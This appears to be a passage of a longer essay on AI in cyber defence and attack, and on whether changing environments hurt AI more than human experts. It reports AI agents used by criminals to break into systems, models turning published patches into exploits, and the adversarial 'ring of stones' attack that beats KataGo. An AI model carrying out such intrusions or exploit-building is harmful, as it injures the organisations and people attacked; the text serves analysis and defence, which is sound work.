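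Results on real flaws were less complete. The systems found 12 flaws in Java projects and supplied 11 patches, but they supplied none for the six flaws they found in C projects. The C projects' maintainers had found and fixed one of those six in the meantime. After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million more to use their systems on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

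By autumn 2026, this kind of work had become routine. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

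This progress weakens the idea that defenders always have to learn from real attacks. When a computer can check whether an attack works, AI can carry out the first three steps of the cycle before any attacker appears, but it can't do this for a scam that depends on whether a cardholder will believe a stranger on the phone.

### Getting the fix to users

A thousand patches a month is more than 30 a day, and a patch protects nobody until people install it. In open-source projects, the fix may also help attackers, because developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

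Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the corresponding updates had shipped. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and worked for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A developer who writes patches faster but releases them on the old schedule may therefore give attackers more published fixes to turn into attacks.

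Releasing updates faster has its own risks. Johnson writes that technology outages in the United States in November 2026 appeared to be partly due to widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Security incident responders were also under strain. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October".

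Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks these risks prevent defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasons. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a piece of malware contacting its owner, but a defender's software often doesn't, since a quiet week may mean that a change worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it is meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

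Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports for human analysts. The NCSC also advises organisations to consider how far an automated action reaches and whether they could reverse it. A company might let an AI disconnect one laptop at night but require approval before it changes a firewall used by the whole firm. These measures could shorten the last two steps considerably without removing people from them. Chismon says reliable automated defence will take more time and research, but doesn't claim that the problem is permanent.

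### Attackers who learn within minutes

Attackers have been quicker to use automation. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that in an attack known as JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. Johnson describes another case in which someone told an agent to break into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without suggesting how, and the agent got in after 90 minutes.

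These examples show that AI can make an attacker's cycle very short, but neither attacker needed a new idea. The agent in Argentina used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Programmers have long known how to prevent this. JadePuffer's operators also made mistakes. An analyst told Axios that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the victim's data had been encrypted in a way that made it unrecoverable.

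On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The consequences ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

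If that is right, what defenders knew still applied. Organisations already knew to install patches, remove forgotten passwords and keep unnecessary systems off the internet, but many had not done so. These precautions matter more now because an agent can find a forgotten key in minutes, whereas an attacker might never have found it before.

The NCSC's account may be incomplete because it can describe only the attacks that it or the victims noticed, and a new kind of attack is harder to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that current tools are easy to detect because they make so many attempts, but that future ones might do more to avoid detection.

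Some of the defenders' experience is becoming less useful. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom software for each target, which makes malware families harder to track. Knowing how one program works therefore helps less against the next, but fixing a weakness that both exploit still works against both.

AI may also start to find attacks that nobody has seen before. On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the test's designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install patches within hours.

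### A head start of several months

The most capable models are usually closed, so their developers can decide who uses them first. This can give defenders time to find flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the length of this head start. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

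AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar estimate of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the head start had shortened.

Suppose a new closed model can find a certain type of flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same six and a half months later. If a software company uses the closed model to fix such a flaw on the first day, a hospital that installs the update within a month is safe from attackers with the open-weight model. A hospital that takes eight months is exposed for about six weeks. Six and a half months is ample time to write a patch, which takes an AI 45 minutes, but little time for organisations that rarely update their systems to install it.

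The NCSC says some attackers buy illegally resold access to closed models, and the estimate does not apply to them. The head start also doesn't help organisations that can't get early access to those models or have nobody to act on the results. Each new model restarts the race, so defenders who used the last head start well still have to use the next one.

### Defences that need no renewal

A defender can avoid this race for some kinds of attack by proving them impossible. A formal proof covers every possible input by reasoning about what the code does, and a computer checks every step. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 64-byte message has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

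Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI could reduce that work, because a computer can check each attempt at a proof, just as it can check whether an attack works. For example, developers might prove that a library, a package of code that other programs use, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it does one thing at a time.

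Within those limits, the proof holds whatever attackers learn. The library's developers need a new proof if they change the code, but they decide when to change it, so attackers no longer determine how quickly defenders must update.

A proof protects a program only against the problems its developers thought to rule out. The SQL injection in Argentina could have worked on a program with no memory errors, because the program would have been following its instructions correctly. Developers could prove that a program never treats a user's text as a database command, but they would have to specify that property separately. No proof about a bank's software could rule out a customer giving a passcode to a criminal.

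Encryption is a lasting defence that rests on experience instead of proof, because its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods, so they had been there from the start.

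Cryptographers trust a system based on experience, after it has survived many attempts to break it. That experience became less reassuring when AI brought new mathematical ability to the search for weaknesses, even though neither the codes nor the data they protect had changed. A test of how well the system had worked in previous years would not have revealed the added risk.

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods. They recommended moving to newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Replacing the defence will take months even for these two companies, which knew about the problem before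 almost anyone else.

Like the switch to chip cards, this is a large cost that the companies may have to pay only once. However, the new standards also rest on problems that people believe are hard but have not proved to be, so another discovery could force organisations to replace them too. Formal proofs of the software would not prevent that. They can show that a program carries out an encryption method exactly as designed, but the method itself could still be weak.

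## Whether a changing environment slows AI more than human experts

Human cryptographers had trusted the weakened systems, so the discovery made part of their experience out of date too. A change therefore puts a model at a disadvantage only if its performance drops more than that of the people who could do its work.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

Whether a change slows AI more than human experts depends on how much accuracy each loses, how long each takes to recover, how many cases each needs to see, and how widely each lesson spreads. Either can do badly on one of these measures and well on another.

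Suppose a fraud model catches 90 per cent of familiar scams and a team of investigators catches 80 per cent. When criminals switch to a new scam, the model drops to 50 per cent and stays there for 30 days, until the bank releases a retrained version that catches 90 per cent again. The investigators drop only to 60 per cent, then improve steadily and are back at 80 after 60 days. If every new scam knocks both sides back to their low points, their average results depend on how often criminals switch:

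| Time between new scams | Model | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 80% | 75% |
| 60 days | 70% | 70% |
| 40 days | 60% | 67% |

After each change, the model loses twice as much performance as the investigators do, as long as both have time to recover. The model still does better overall if changes are more than 60 days apart. If the bank could release its retrained model after 15 days, the model would do better than the investigators in all three rows.

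*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) separately measures the initial drop in performance after an environment changes and the subsequent recovery, for 20 AI models working as agents in 18 environments. Changes to the available resources caused the largest immediate loss, about 40 points of the agents' performance advantage. But the initial drop poorly predicted how much loss remained several tasks later, because agents recovered better from some kinds of change than from others that had hurt them about equally at first.

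Many tests of drift also put AI at a disadvantage by using a model that is never updated. Researchers trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from 2025, but no one has tested human analysts who had learned nothing new about malware for 12 years. A fairer test would compare analysts with a model that its owner keeps updating, and would include the cost and delay of the updates.

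*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) puts the delay between detecting drift and releasing a corrected model at hours to weeks. The firm has to keep operating in the meantime, so the paper proposes holding some human staff in reserve, as a manufacturer keeps spare stock in case a supplier fails. The investigators in the example would be most valuable in the first 30 days after a change, when they catch more than the model does.

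### When a simple rule beats a complex model

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple decision rules, argues that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined worlds such as chess. He thinks simpler rules of the kind people use can do better where surprises are common. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu.

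*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's system with a rule that predicts the next figure will be the same as the latest one. The rule was more accurate. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, which covers the record from March 2007 to August 2015, Google's system underestimated flu in the summer of 2009, when swine flu broke out unexpectedly. Google updated the system three times after that, then quietly shut it down in 2015.

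The simple rule of repeating last week's figure can be more accurate than a model. Suppose flu accounts for 2, 3, 5 and then 6 per cent of visits in four successive weeks. After the first week, the rule is wrong by 1, 2 and 1 percentage points. Suppose also that news coverage makes healthy people search for flu twice as often as before. A model that learned the old relation between searches and illness will estimate 4, 6, 10 and 12 per cent, and its estimates will stay at double the true figures until someone corrects it. The change in searches doesn't affect the rule, which uses only the previous week's figure.

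This supports the window calculation for drifting data more than it supports human expertise. The rule amounts to using the shortest possible window, which suits flu figures because each one averages a large number of visits and so has little noise. A computer can follow the rule as easily as a person can. Google could also have fed the latest official figure into its model, which would then have adapted too. The rule also always lags at the start of the flu season, when anyone who knows the calendar expects a rise.

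### Go programs and the ring of stones

Go provides clearer evidence of AI failing where people do not. The rules stay the same, so only the opponent's play changes.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against several superhuman programs. The attacker could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move, so extra computing power did not remove the weakness.

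KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then adjusted their attacker, which won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the new attack to the training data. The researchers then built another attacker, which made a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move in that test, so the two percentages don't show how much the extra training helped. Both are lower than the original attack's success rate against an undefended KataGo, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

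A person who had lost a round ring of stones this way would probably be suspicious of an oblong one. KataGo did not generalize from round rings to oblong ones, even with far more examples than a person would need. General-purpose language models may do better, since most of those tested on newly coined words kept the same label for at least 90% of sentences.

KataGo also faced a harder test than any human champion has. The researchers could practise against a fixed copy of the program for as long as they liked. A human champion would notice losing the same way twice, and attackers can't practise on a fixed copy of a person. People may have blind spots as bad as KataGo's, but attackers can't search for them as easily. This protects human experts in practice, even if it makes the comparison of skill unequal.

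### How human expertise goes out of date

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over whether to trust experts' intuition. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In a 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must have stable relations between what the expert sees and what happens, and the expert needs enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those relations.

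Drift undermines the first condition and label delay undermines the second, so both hurt an investigator's intuition as well as a fraud model. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound. An investigator whose intuition is out of date may feel as confident as ever, while a bank can at least monitor its model's scores for signs of trouble.

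People have recently misjudged one fast-changing field, AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI forecasting systems had no advantage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it had solved one by the end of November.

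Organisations can also lose lessons that are still true. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner production, Lanier Benkard found that the labour needed for each aircraft fell as workers gained experience, but rose again after production slowed. Economists call this organisational forgetting. It happens when workers leave and when those who stay lose skills they don't use. The knowledge Lockheed lost had not gone stale, since workers still attached the wings the same way.

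AI has an advantage over human experts when an old scam returns, as some spam tricks did. A bank can store a model and its training data and restore both exactly years later, but the investigators who remember the scam may have retired.

Teaching a large staff also takes time. Suppose a bank has 600 investigators and can take 30 of them off their cases each week for a course on a new scam. The last group finishes after 20 weeks, compared with the four days the bank needed in the earlier example to put a new model into use everywhere. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, the bank also has to teach 120 newcomers everything the leavers knew.

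People keep an advantage where useful information is scarce or hard to write down. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang built an AI analyst and compared its share-price forecasts with those of professionals. The AI beat most of the human analysts, especially when there was a lot of public information to process. The humans did better on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Combining the two sets of forecasts greatly reduced extreme errors. The study measured accuracy rather than adaptation, but it gives some support to Gigerenzer's view because the usual patterns from the past often stop holding when a company is in distress.

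### A prediction about forecasting, tested

Geopolitical forecasting offers the most direct comparison of people and AI in a changing world, because elections, wars and markets keep producing situations nobody has seen before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They reasoned that good human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy.

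Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run tournaments since 2024 in which AI systems (bots) and professional forecasters answer the same questions. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the result with the combined forecasts of ten professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave an event a 50 per cent chance, the professionals gave it 61 per cent, and it happened, the bots would score about −20.

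| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so chance could easily explain it. That p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so one team could have been noticeably better without the tournament detecting it. The best individuals were still human, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

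ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. The institute acknowledged that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how they would compare now.

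Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly to this. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the test compares AI that keeps improving with a "frozen human baseline". In 2024 the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The malware tests were unfair in the opposite direction. The firm also explains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute agrees about the questions and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this flaw, and they also found AI and human forecasters nearly level.

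Some of the AI systems may be relying on human judgement. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten those prices by 11 August, so this criticism applies to the people as well. On Metaculus, the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

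Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, since near-equality is not meaningful outperformance, but their reason for it looks weaker. If human forecasters were close to the limit, the best should do little better than other professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. It places the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50 under good conditions. That estimate relies partly on Samotsvety's own account of its record, but it suggests that professionals still have room to improve.

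The essay also makes three guesses at where AI might level off, by analogy with earlier advances in prediction and in chess. The guesses are scores of 56, 65 and 85. If a market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happens, an AI with those scores would typically have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, respectively. People could reasonably disagree about whether a four-point gain is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

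### How forecasting systems keep up with events

The near-tie suggests that ordinary change in world affairs does not slow AI much more than it slows people. This is partly because forecasting systems can look up the news. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt. One that combined OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025, with a news service came fourth, ahead of several that used newer models. The ranking shows that an older model with access to recent news can compete with newer ones, but it doesn't show whether the bot's absolute accuracy fell over time.

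Speed also helps AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He says a language model can take half an hour to do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it needs fewer of the mental shortcuts that people call judgement. After a surprise, an AI system could redo hundreds of forecasts before a human team had finished discussing one.

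AI might not revise its forecasts well. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research finding that language models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence appears. The prompt that Metaculus gives its bots may add to this caution because it includes the line "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions but bad at a turning point.

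But reacting quickly can also be a mistake. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that American interest rates would stop rising. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and that they were right. An AI system that relied on market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. Good Judgment chose this example to make its own case, and one example can't show whether human experts or AI systems are usually better at telling a real change from a false alarm.

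The tournaments also favour questions with clear answers within a few months. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some event occurred. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. A bank that asks how criminals would respond to a new security check is asking a conditional question, so AI systems that match human forecasters on ordinary questions may not match them in planning against an adversary.

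### One lesson for every copy, and one weakness

A bank can update every copy of its model at once, but because the copies are identical, a trick that fools one fools them all. In Go, the ring-of-stones attack even beat programs that other teams had built.

Suppose a new scam gets past a bank's model every time but fools only 30 per cent of investigators, who differ in experience and temperament. Criminals attempt it at a steady rate. The bank takes 20 days to notice the scam and another 20 to release a corrected model, so the model misses 40 days' worth of frauds. The bank trains its investigators in groups over the 20 weeks after it notices, so their average wait is about ten and a half weeks. If each investigator catches the scam every time after training, the investigators miss 30 per cent of the frauds during the first 20 days and the average wait, or about 28 days' worth. They miss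 fewer frauds than the model even though training them takes much longer than correcting it. The model would miss fewer if the bank could correct it within a week of noticing the scam.

The damage also depends on how easily criminals can find the weakness. If they can download the same model, they can test as many variations as they like in private, but if they can only submit real payments, each attempt uses up a stolen card and may alert the bank. Human investigators differ from one another, so criminals can't be sure that a trick that worked on one will work on the next.

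A bank could get some of this variety by using several different models. The Metaculus results are somewhat encouraging. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so the bots can't all have made identical mistakes. But adding more bots soon stopped helping, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Most of that decline probably came from including weak bots, so it doesn't show how many errors the good ones share. An attacker looking for a shared weakness is also a harsher test than questions about the news.

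### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody has yet compared people with regularly updated AI under the same series of changes. An online marketplace that screens its listings for scams would be a suitable setting, and a realistic simulation of one with paid participants would avoid harming real customers.

Researchers would assign listings at random to four groups of screeners: a frozen model, a model that its developers may update at any time, experienced human moderators, and moderators who use the updated model. All four would get the same information and learn the true answers after the same delay. The researchers would then introduce changes on secret dates, including harmless shifts in what people sell and new scams. A few should be false alarms, such as a worrying news story that has no effect on the listings, to catch screeners who overreact.

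The new scams would have to come from people trying to get past the screeners. Each group of screeners would face its own team of attackers, because a trick designed to beat a model is weak evidence of how easily someone could beat a moderator. The teams would have equal skill, pay and time, and they should not get a private copy of the model unless real criminals could obtain one.

For each change, the researchers would record the four quantities and the number of honest listings blocked, since a screener can seem to recover by rejecting everything. To measure how far a lesson spreads, they could test each group on variations of the scam, comparable to the oblong ring in Go, and test moderators who had not seen the scam but whose colleagues had. They could also borrow a check from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, which follows 487 cases in which a model had correctly recorded both a fact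 that was about to change and one that would stay true. This separates failing to revise old knowledge from never having had it, and the same test would work on people.

The number of changes matters more than the number of listings. A hundred thousand listings around a single new scam would show precisely how each group handled that scam, but almost nothing about how they would handle the next. Thirty changes at intervals of 60 days would take nearly five years. Running ten separate marketplaces at once, with three changes each, would take six months but would need ten sets of moderators. The researchers could rerun the AI groups cheaply from saved copies, but they would need new moderators for every repeat, because the previous ones would already know the scams.

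A changing environment would be a particular handicap for AI if the updated model still lost more performance than the moderators despite prompt retraining. If only the frozen model fell behind, the cause would be poor maintenance. The number of cases each group needed to adapt would matter most where confirmed scams are rare, since retraining faster does not produce more of them.
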